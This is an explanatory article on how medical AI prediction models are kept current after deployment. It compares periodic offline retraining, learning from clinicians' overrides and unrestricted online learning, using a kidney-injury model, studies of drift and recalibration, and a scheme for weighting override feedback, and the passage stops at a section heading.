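# Offline and online learning in high-risk medical AI, and the dispute over real-time adaptation

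## Three ways a deployed medical model can learn

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate and suggest doses. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to the records of past patients instead of writing its rules by hand. As the patient population ages, laboratories buy new analysers and doctors change their treatments, the model may no longer fit current patients.

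Developers can update a deployed medical model in three ways. They can retrain it at intervals away from the clinic, correct it using clinicians' objections and patients' outcomes, or let it adjust itself while it is in use. The third option is disputed, and its critics think it unsuitable for high-risk medical decisions without strict safeguards.

The example throughout is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Clinicians recognise the injury from a rise in blood creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear) or a fall in urine output. It is common in hospital. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, put its incidence at 16% in a German community hospital and 23% in a German heart and diabetes centre. Suppose a hospital runs a model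 that estimates each patient's chance of developing the injury within 48 hours, and the software alerts the ward when the estimate passes a threshold.

### Parameters, training and deployment

In its simplest form (a logistic regression) such a model computes a weighted sum:

log-odds of injury = b₀ + b₁ × (recent rise in creatinine) + b₂ × (age) + …

The numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on are the model's parameters. A neural network may have millions of them, usually called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's predictions for past patients come close to their actual outcomes. The aim is accuracy on new patients, so developers hold back some records from training and test the model on those.

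Deployment comes next. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses the term to mean everything between a regulator's authorisation and the first use: delivery, installation, setup and configuration. For the kidney model, this includes routine but important work, such as making sure that the hospital's creatinine field feeds the right input.

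Hospitals often receive a locked model, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines in its glossary as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. This definition needs a small amendment for systems that generate text, because many of them choose words partly at random. Locking such a system fixes the probability of each possible output for a given input, but the output itself can still vary.

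Locking the parameters doesn't freeze everything the ward sees, either. Koen Cobbaert (2021), in *Software as a Medical Device*, describes locked models whose users can still choose the operating point, trading missed cases against false alarms. If the hospital lowers its alert threshold from 20% to 15%, nurses get more alerts from exactly the same parameters. (The FDA's wording is stricter, and rules out changes to the configuration too.)

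### Drift

A locked model can perform worse over time even though the model itself doesn't change. The cause is drift, which is change in patients, equipment or practice that makes past performance a poor guide to present performance. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) lists patient characteristics, disease prevalence and health policy among the things that change.

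*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome holds. For example, the hospital admits older patients, but age affects kidney risk as it did before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. If the wards adopt a gentler fluid protocol, a given rise in creatinine may no longer indicate the same danger, which would make b₁ wrong. Software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Repairing concept drift usually requires labelled data, in this case records of which patients developed the injury, and these cost money and take time to collect.

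Davis and colleagues observed drift in models that predict kidney injury. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) recounts how they built several models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models ranked patients about as well as before. Their c-statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops the injury than to one who does not, stayed near 0.75, where random guessing would give 0.5. But every model increasingly overestimated risk as the true incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have forecast 15 too many injuries per thousand admissions by the end.

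The patients had meanwhile become older and more often diabetic, which would ordinarily raise predictions. That suggests some concept drift in addition to the covariate shift.

A worse case from the same article is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data from Great Britain and Ireland, the average risk it predicted rose from 5.6% at the start of 2001–2011 to 7.6% at the end, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

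Drift is not inevitable, though. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained models on earlier years at their two German hospitals and tested them on later ones, up to 2021 and so into the pandemic. Predicted probabilities moved away from observed rates for sepsis and delirium, but not for acute kidney injury. Even for sepsis and delirium, the researchers found no loss in the models' usefulness for decisions. Their test period was three or four years, compared with nine for the veterans' models, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Either way, a hospital has to measure drift at its own site, because a model's age alone doesn't show whether it has drifted.

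### What makes a decision high-risk

IMDRF lists three considerations for judging whether a device performs well enough: how serious the condition is, whether earlier screening or later confirmation can catch an error, and how much action the output triggers, especially when treatment starts automatically without clinician review.

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, use similar considerations to sort the work of clinical AI agents in kidney care into three risk tiers. A clinical AI agent is software that follows a patient's data continuously and proposes or carries out tasks within set limits. The agent would do low-risk work by itself, such as watching laboratory trends, spotting a missing test or drafting a note. A clinician would have to confirm moderate-risk steps, such as proposing a medication adjustment or recommending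 a kidney consultation. Only clinicians would make high-risk decisions, such as starting or stopping immunosuppressive drugs, changing a dialysis prescription in ways that affect blood pressure and circulation, or escalating care for the critically ill.

On this view, risk depends more on how a prediction is used than on the prediction itself. The kidney model's estimate of 30% might prompt a repeat blood test, a call to a nephrologist or a change in dialysis, and the harm from the same error in b₁ would differ greatly between them. The authors add that the thresholds should vary with the setting, so that an intensive care unit might require approval for steps that a long-term monitoring programme could automate.

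### The three modes in the nephrology review

The same review contains the three definitions on which the rest of the discussion depends.

Offline retraining ("offline learning" in the paper) means periodically retraining or recalibrating a model on curated datasets, then evaluating the updated model retrospectively before it goes into use. Recalibration changes less than retraining does, because it adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed rates and leaves the rest of the model as it was. In the kidney model, this might mean changing only b₀.

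Supervised adaptive learning uses structured feedback to guide targeted changes to the model. This feedback may be clinicians' decisions to reject or modify a recommendation (overrides), confirmed outcomes, or systematic analyses of errors. People evaluate the result before it reaches patients, though this is clear from the passage around the definition, not the definition itself.

Online learning updates a model as each case or small batch arrives. Unrestricted online learning does this during clinical deployment, changing the system's behaviour in real time with no check before release and no preset bounds on the changes.

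Thongprayoon and colleagues conclude that, unless strict safeguards govern it, unrestricted online learning probably doesn't suit "high-risk medical decision environments". This conclusion is hedged and conditional, but people could easily quote it as a ban. It also refers to high-risk *environments*, while the tiers above sort individual tasks, so it is unclear whether it covers a low-risk task in a high-risk environment, such as a model that only reminds intensive care nurses about missing blood tests.

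The authors argue for this conclusion but do not test it. They describe their work as a narrative review and conceptual synthesis, analyse no new data, and acknowledge that parts of the framework still need empirical validation. They give no citation for the sentence on online learning. It deserves weight as the judgement of people who know kidney care, but it does not establish that self-updating models harm more patients than models that staff retrain twice a year.

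In their review, Thongprayoon and colleagues contrast supervised evaluation cycles with "continuous unsupervised online learning". They use "unsupervised" to mean "without human review", as their repeated contrast with institutional oversight shows. The word is easy to misread because in machine learning it normally means "without labels", and the FDA's glossary definition covers only algorithms that train solely on unlabelled data.

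Learning can be supervised in one sense but not the other. Suppose the kidney model's software waits 48 hours, reads from the laboratory system whether the patient developed the injury, and adjusts its parameters accordingly. An engineer would call this supervised learning because every update uses a label, but it is unsupervised in the review's sense because nobody looks at the updates. The reverse is true when an algorithm sorts unlabelled records into groups and a committee examines the groups before anyone uses them. An engineer would call that unsupervised, but it is supervised in the review's sense.

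### Five questions inside "online" and "offline"

The terms "online" and "offline" cause similar trouble on a larger scale, because each combines answers to five separate questions: how often the model changes, whether it learns from verified labels, whether an update must pass a release check before use, whether the update is global or local, and whether the range of possible changes is limited.

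Most people take "online" to refer to how often a model updates, which is a matter of degree. Afdideh and colleagues describe a spectrum from batch retraining on all the data, through learning on a moving window of recent data, to online learning proper. QRISK, a risk model that its developers update yearly, is towards the slow end. The models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) are in the middle. They predicted 28-day survival for patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York City, where treatments and outcomes were changing quickly. The software monitored calibration on a sliding window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when miscalibration passed a threshold.

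A model cannot usefully learn faster than its labels arrive. For a model of 28-day survival, a patient's outcome may not be known for up to four weeks, while the outcome for the kidney model can be available in two days. Labels also differ in quality. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues could identify kidney injury by applying standard clinical criteria, but for sepsis and delirium they relied on the diagnostic codes that hospitals assign at discharge, which don't show when the condition began. An override is even weaker evidence, because it shows that a doctor disagreed with the alert but not that the kidneys were fine.

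A release check is a test that an updated model must pass before it affects patients, whether people or a preset rule decides the result. It is easy to confuse with a trigger, which determines when to update. The miscalibration threshold in the COVID-19 models was a trigger, and such a threshold doesn't by itself establish that the new version is better than the old one. A model can be updated frequently and still have a release check. For example, the kidney software could compute new parameters after every patient but not use them on the ward until they passed a test on Friday.

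A global update goes to every copy of the device, and a local update goes to one hospital or one patient. Cobbaert uses three scenarios to distinguish local change from models that teach themselves in the field, which people tend to associate with each other. In one, the manufacturer learns from real-world data, reviews the changes and releases a new locked version to the market. In another, a model that doses medication for Parkinson's disease adapts to a single patient as the illness progresses, with no explicit action by the manufacturer or the user. In the last, the model learns in the background from one site's data, and a clinician, engineer or patient decides whether to use the updated model.

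Adapting a model locally can improve its performance. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) reports that a 20-variable kidney model transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and performed better after local refitting.

Finally, bounds limit how far an update can go. Cobbaert's Parkinson's model learns online and continuously, but stays "within the manufacturer's boundaries". IMDRF makes a related distinction between customisation, which chooses among settings the manufacturer has already validated, and localisation, which retrains the model on a site's own data and can therefore produce parameters nobody has seen before. Afdideh and colleagues use "bounded" differently, to mean learning that accumulates over a fixed list of new tasks rather than an endless stream, so a kidney model could meet their definition even if its weights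 changed a lot.

The table follows the kidney model through the three modes. The details are illustrative, and another hospital could fill in several cells differently.

| | Offline retraining | Supervised adaptive learning | Unrestricted online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Staff refit the model to recent admissions | Nephrologists study dismissed alerts and missed injuries; developers correct the pattern they find | Software adjusts the weights as each 48-hour result arrives |
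| How often | Every six months | When a review finds a fault | After every patient |
| Verified labels | Yes, from curated records | Yes for confirmed outcomes; overrides need review first | Laboratory results, with nobody checking them |
| Release check | Retrospective test | Human evaluation | None |
| Global or local | Either | Local in this case | Local in this case |
| Bounded range | Optional | Confined to the fault | No |

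The last column counts as *unrestricted* only because of its entries for the release check and the bounds. Thongprayoon and colleagues allow an exception for unrestricted learning under strict safeguards, which is close to a contradiction if read literally. The safeguards they describe nearby include drift detection, decision logs, monitoring of overrides, and formal re-evaluation before redeployment. If every update must wait for that re-evaluation, the model no longer changes its behaviour in real time, and the exception allows nothing. If preset bounds, automatic tests and close monitoring can be enough, the exception does permit real-time learning, and the dispute is over whether those measures would catch a bad update, such as one learned from a run of faulty creatinine results, before it reached a patient.

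## Periodic offline retraining

A hospital can avoid the dispute over real-time adaptation by retraining the kidney model offline and having staff test every change before it is used on the ward. In several recent simulations, offline retraining recovered much of the performance lost to drift, but manufacturers of authorised medical devices rarely report using it.

### When to retrain

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) lists the recognised triggers for retraining: a given amount of new data, drift in the data, a fall in measured performance, or a fixed weekly or monthly schedule. A fixed schedule is the easiest to plan around, but the hospital will sometimes update a model unnecessarily or wait months to repair a faulty one.

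Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, simulated the alternative on 1.74 million surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, then followed them to 2023. Software kept a running estimate of each model's calibration and raised an alert when the errors grew. It also selected the recent cases that represented the new conditions, and a statistical test on these cases determined whether to recalibrate the model.

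Over ten years, the mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Updating every six months would have meant 20 updates for each model. Four of the twelve updates came in 2014, right after training, and another four came in 2020, when the pandemic began.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing of retraining as a trade-off. Retraining costs money and a new version carries its own risks, so the best schedule depends on both of these, on how serious the model's mistakes are, and on how well it will perform in future. This calculation is awkward for the kidney model because it means weighing staff time against missed injuries.

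### Labels and a separate test set

The kidney model's labels are quick to obtain and require no extra testing, because the laboratory measures creatinine anyway. When outcomes take longer, developers have to exclude their newest data. Davis and colleagues left out every operation from the last quarter of 2023 to allow time for the 30-day outcomes.

Diagnostic labels can take far more work to produce. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how 300 test patients were labelled. A local team made a diagnosis, an investigator verified it, and a panel of specialists made the final diagnosis. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients. No hospital could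 repeat this process every month to produce new labels.

Developers should put all of a patient's admissions in either the training set or the test set. If the kidney model trains on a man's March admission and is tested on his May admission, it may score well partly because it has already learned from his case. The test admissions should also come later than the training admissions, since the hospital wants to know how the model will do on future patients.

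### Recalibrating, refitting or rebuilding

The smallest repair is recalibration, for which the formula is:

logit(p′) = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). An analyst estimates a and b by running a logistic regression on recent patients, with the old model's log-odds as the only input. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) calls this method logistic calibration. The analyst can also fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) calls intercept recalibration.

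Suppose that among patients for whom the kidney model predicts a 20% risk, only 10% now develop the injury. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With b = 1, the correction therefore multiplies the odds by (1/9) ÷ (1/4) = 4/9, which makes a = ln(4/9), or about −0.81. Everyone else's odds shrink by the same factor. A patient at 50% has odds of 1, which become 4/9, and odds of 4/9 correspond to a risk of 4/13, or about 31%. In the kidney model's formula, all this amounts to subtracting 0.81 from b₀. (In practice the analyst would estimate a from patients at every level of risk, not from one group.)

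The correction also changes which patients trigger an alert. If the ward keeps its threshold at 20%, the software will now alert nurses only about patients whom the old version placed at 36% or higher. The hospital has to decide whether it wants this change.

Changing b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) tested a model on 152 later patients and found that it still ranked them well by risk, with a c-statistic (also called the AUC or AUROC) of 0.88. But the calibration slope, which corresponds to b, was 0.58 instead of the ideal 1. For illustration, setting b to 0.58 and a to 0 lowers a prediction of 90% to 78% and raises one of 10% to 22%.

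Recalibration can't change the order in which the model ranks patients as long as b is positive. It is enough when the ranking is right and only the sizes of the risks are wrong, which is roughly the advice in *Learning from drops* (2026). When the ranking is wrong, the developers have to refit b₁ and the other coefficients. For example, the kidney model might give 40% to a patient with a sharp rise in creatinine and 25% to an older patient with a small one. If the wards' gentler fluid protocol brings the first patient's true risk down to 15%, the order should reverse, but every choice of a and positive b leaves the first patient on top. The developers may need a new model if a useful new blood test appears or the inputs relate to the outcome in a way that the old formula can't express.

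Refitting everything needs much more data, although it may look like the safer choice. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score estimated each student's chance of having attempted suicide in the past year. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 throughout, but in 2017 the share of students who reported an attempt was 82.5% of what the score predicted.

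They then compared ways of updating the score using between 250 and 4,000 newly labelled students. With 250, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, so the refitted score ranked students worse than the 2015 version. Changing only the intercept beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey, because only about 19 to 27 of the 250 students reported an attempt, too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 predictors. In 2021 the old score was still well calibrated, and updating it mostly added noise.

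These numbers come from anonymous school surveys, so they won't apply exactly to hospital records, but the shortage of events will. At the 6.2% incidence the veterans' hospitals had reached by 2012, 250 admissions would give the kidney model's developers about 16 injuries to learn from.

### Testing and releasing a version

Before release, developers run the old and new versions on the same held-back patients. Fibresolve is a rare published example from an authorised product. Its maker, IMVARIA, changed it under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA had authorised with the device and which set out what could change and how to test it. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds age, sex and a measurement of lung capacity, and the software uses version 1 when the lung measurement is missing.

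On the 300 test patients, whose data had not been used in training, version 2 detected 44.6% of the fibrosis cases, compared with 41.0% for version 1. It correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but version 2 passed its preset test, which required it to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1.

This release procedure is careful, but it is weak evidence that the update dealt with drift. The developers trained version 2's new component on the same group of patients as version 1, and the test patients came from collections that closed in 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the two versions only on past patients, so their results don't show how well either version works for patients in 2026.

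A new version also needs testing where it will run. The electronic records company Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version had fixed coefficients, while the second trains on each site's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, but it still produced many false alerts.

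### How much models decay and how much retraining restores

The most detailed recent test of retraining schedules comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 emergency visits to build a model that estimates, when a child arrives, the probability that the hospital will admit them. Adding up these probabilities forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The researchers replayed five years of visits under ten retraining schedules, seven of which appear here.

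| Retraining schedule | Mean AUC | Mean daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

In a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department, the daily error in bed forecasts grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024 without retraining. With weekly retraining, the error fell slightly, from 2.47 to 1.78 beds. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. The AUC was a poor guide to these errors, because a model retrained every three years ranked children as well as the weekly one but had more than twice the error in its bed forecasts.

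These conditions are close to ideal for frequent retraining, because the label (admitted or sent home) is known by the end of the visit and a full training run takes about five minutes on the hospital's research computers. The study simulated bed planning, so it can't show how retraining would affect treatment decisions.

Retraining worked less well in a second simulation. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model on the 2016 and 2017 visits to a general hospital in the Perth area and tested it on the next six years. Without retraining, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day. Half-yearly retraining cut this to 4.02 and quarterly retraining to 4.48, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. However, the error kept rising under both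 schedules.

One possible reason is that each retraining used all the earlier data, so data reflecting a recent change in patients made up only a small part of the training set. Dropping old records is also risky. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on feedback loops that found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data alone.

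How fast a model decays also depends on how its developers built it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared suicide-risk models of different ages at two US health systems. With one method, an eight-year-old model performed 18.0% worse than a new one at Mass General Brigham and 24.8% worse at Duke. With another method, performance fell only 1.77% over eight years at Duke, but worst-case performance was poor from the start.

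Some models gain little from retraining. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a model separately on each year of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The 2008 version scored an AUC of 0.852, only 0.026 below the 2017 version's 0.878. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and in Perth ranking held up when other aspects of performance did not.

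Recalibration alone restored less in the surgical models. Davis and colleagues found that it stabilized the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly at a fixed cut-off. The readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy, but it identified a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had at first.

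Recalibrating the pneumonia model for the whole population improved its calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of the operations, than for women. A hospital that checks only the overall figures would miss this difference.

### Stale versions, late labels and the cost of curation

Even when an update works well, its training data starts to go out of date before the model is released. Suppose the kidney team closes its dataset on 30 June, spends July checking records and August testing, and releases the new version on 1 September. If the next release comes on 1 March, the model in use at the end of February will have been trained only on patients from June or earlier. A model of 30-day mortality would be a month further behind, because each patient's outcome takes 30 days to establish.

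An eight-month gap between releases may be harmless if drift is slow, but a sudden change can occur before the next release. Early in the pandemic, one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts than before, and its operators temporarily turned it off, according to earlier research cited by Davis and colleagues. Turning a model off is a reasonable fallback if it only advises, but it is less attractive if the ward has come to depend on the alerts.

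More frequent releases would narrow the gap, but data preparation and evaluation usually limit them more than computing time does. Training may take five minutes, but staff may first spend weeks finding missing results, reconciling changed laboratory codes and confirming doubtful diagnoses. They then have to repeat the whole evaluation. If clinicians acted on the model's alerts, the recent outcomes also partly reflect the model's influence.

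### How often manufacturers retrain authorised devices

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) searched the FDA's approval documents for signs of retraining, covering 416 AI devices with 567 approvals up to July 2023. Manufacturers bring most new devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The paper counted an approval as an update when the manufacturer compared the device with its own earlier AI product of the same type.

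They found that 101 devices had received at least one update, but manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six, or 1.4% of all the devices studied. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task. One fracture detector, for example, expanded from wrists to ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. Updates of any kind came a median of 17 months after the previous approval. Manufacturers of the six retrained devices gave few details. Three gave some idea of how much data they had used, while another said only that it had trained the algorithm on "a larger database".

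The true rate is probably higher. About twenty more devices had algorithm changes that the documents don't explain, and some of these may have involved retraining. The method also misses any change that did not lead to a new approval. Researchers can't infer retraining from reports of failing models either. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it.

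Wu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers have more incentive to add new features, which help to sell a device, than to retrain its model, which requires new data, expert labels and much of the regulatory work of a first approval. In Europe, too, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) finds that paperwork and costs often lead manufacturers to sell a static model.

Retraining also calls for caution because it can make a model less accurate at the hospital where it was first trained. In a case study, the same researchers trained models to find pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays from three US hospitals, then updated each model with 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals. On average, the AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the original one. The model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) improved from 0.645 to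 0.883 on X-rays from a Boston hospital but dropped from 0.835 to 0.691 on X-rays from the NIH.

Mixing old images with the new ones might have prevented some of the loss, and three datasets can't represent every product. But a manufacturer that retrains a model on one customer's data and sends the updated model to all its customers could plausibly cause the same kind of loss.

More recent counts cover permission to retrain, not retraining itself. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Use is growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared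 Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Retraining was among the changes these plans most often covered. None of the public summaries stated how much drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital buying one of these devices can't learn from the summary how far performance may fall before the manufacturer has to act.

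## Learning from clinicians' overrides and patients' outcomes

A hospital that retrains its kidney model every six months may take most of that time to fix a fault that its nurses noticed in the first week. If the nurses keep dismissing the alert for patients recovering from heart surgery, the dismissals suggest where the model is wrong, and developers can correct that part without rebuilding the rest. This kind of supervised adaptive learning is difficult because clinicians also dismiss correct advice, often for reasons unrelated to its quality.

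### What the software records

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) details how software could turn overrides into training data. The authors work at Altitude, a company building such a system, and had not yet reported any validation of it.

Under their scheme, the software records every recommendation it makes. Suppose the kidney software starts to recommend actions as well as estimate risk. A 70-year-old man who takes ibuprofen has rising creatinine, and the software recommends stopping the ibuprofen and repeating the blood test in six hours. The doctor stops the drug but orders the test for the next morning. The record would contain the patient's state at the time, the recommendation, the doctor's response (accept, modify or reject), the action she took and her identity. Two days later, the software would add the outcome, in this case whether the man developed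 kidney injury.

The record also includes the organisation's payment contract, because Singh and colleagues think the best action depends partly on it. Patients might reasonably object, since a system trained this way could give different advice to two people with the same illness.

A modification is the most informative response, because the doctor's change shows that the recommendation was nearly right and in which direction to adjust it. A rejection is less useful, particularly if the software doesn't record what the doctor did instead.

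The scheme is meant for long-term conditions such as heart failure, where the same clinicians see the same patients repeatedly. The authors roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 such patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would produce at least half a million records in six months. But much of this data is hard to interpret.

### What an override means

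Clinicians often override computer advice. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Rates for AI systems may be lower. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) gives a range of 12% to 38%, although only four of its 50 studies reported override rates.

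A high override rate doesn't mean the advice was bad. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts checked overrides against patients' charts and guidelines, and judged from 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. A common reason for overriding a dose alert was "will adjust dose as recommended", which the software counts as an override even though the doctor is following the advice.

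*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports a similar case from kidney care. An alert about high blood pressure in chronic kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, they chose one of three reasons: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of these means the alert was wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that nurses may also dismiss an alert just because it duplicates an earlier one.

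Clinicians who disagree with the software may be mistaken. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and then three months later with an AI model's answers. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They later rejected the model's answer in 104 of these, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104.

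The test favoured the model because the researchers used only images on which two specialists agreed, and the model was right on 95 of the 100. But developers who treated those 104 rejections as corrections would have retrained a good model on mostly wrong labels.

Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides into five types before learning from them. Their examples involve SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

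| Type of override | Why the clinician departs from the advice | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the record lacks | The patient has said that he doesn't take his tablets | The patient information the system uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because potassium is high | The system's scores for each action |
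| Workflow | Agrees but can't act now | The visit is too short to counsel the patient | Nothing |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's description of local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

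Clinicians rarely label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer the type. It could use the reason the clinician selects, the action they take instead, their past overrides and the behaviour of colleagues. For example, if 85% of highly capable colleagues accept what one clinician rejects, the system would be more likely to classify the rejection as a capability override. This is a sensible guess, but it would count against a doctor who was the only one to notice a real problem.

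### When the clinician knows more than the model

Developers can easily misuse overrides based on information missing from the record. Suppose a doctor dismisses a kidney alert because the patient's daughter says his creatinine has been high for years. If developers train the model to lower its estimate for similar records, it may learn to ignore high creatinine in anyone without an earlier result on file, and some of those patients will have a new kidney injury. It is better to add the missing history to the record.

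The best evidence on this problem comes from software that drafts clinical notes. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians had edited a language model's draft. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For instance, a doctor might add a laboratory result that the software never received. A model trained to reproduce such notes learns to write results that were not in its inputs.

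To test this, the researchers simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, because real edits are not public. They used one language model to revise drafts written by three smaller ones until the content matched summaries that clinicians had written, then trained the smaller models on the revised drafts. All three came closer to the clinicians' summaries but became less faithful to the patients' notes. One model's average accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

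The researchers then undid the unsupported edits before training. The models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the notes. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and found that the model trained on filtered edits was at least as well supported as the untrained model in nine cases. The filter was another language model, and for one set of drafts it agreed with clinicians only 78% of the time about whether an edit was supported. A hospital using this method would still have to check a sample of the edits by hand.

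### From a choice to a score

For judgement overrides, the system has to turn a choice into a number. Singh and colleagues give each possible action a score R, which represents its value for a patient in a given state, and estimate the scores from clinicians' choices. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, from people's preferences between two answers. The formula is:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(k) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

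Here r is the recommendation, a′ is the clinician's alternative, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability. The new element is β(k), which depends on the clinician's capability k, a number between 0 and 1 for the type of decision in question:

β(k) = β₀ + β₁k

Suppose the alternative is better and its score is one point higher. If β is 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the clinician prefers it. If β is 0.3, the chance is 57%, not much better than a coin toss. The choices of clinicians with a low β are therefore weak evidence of which action is better, and the training procedure gives them less weight.

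The system must estimate both the scores and the clinicians' capabilities, so it alternates between them. It holds the scores fixed and rates each clinician by how well the scores predict that clinician's actions, then holds the ratings fixed and re-estimates the scores. Singh and colleagues propose updating capabilities weekly and scores monthly, because they consider periodic retraining more stable than online updates early in deployment. The recommendations would change only at these updates, even though clinicians' feedback arrives continuously.

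The procedure is circular because it rates clinicians as capable when they agree with its scores, then adjusts those scores towards the judgments of the clinicians it rates as capable. If the leading group of clinicians is wrong, the system could converge on their error.

As a safeguard, Singh and colleagues leave patients' outcomes out of the training formula and use them to test the result on held-back records. If the actions the system now prefers tend to accompany worse outcomes, developers reject the new scores and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

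### Suppression bias

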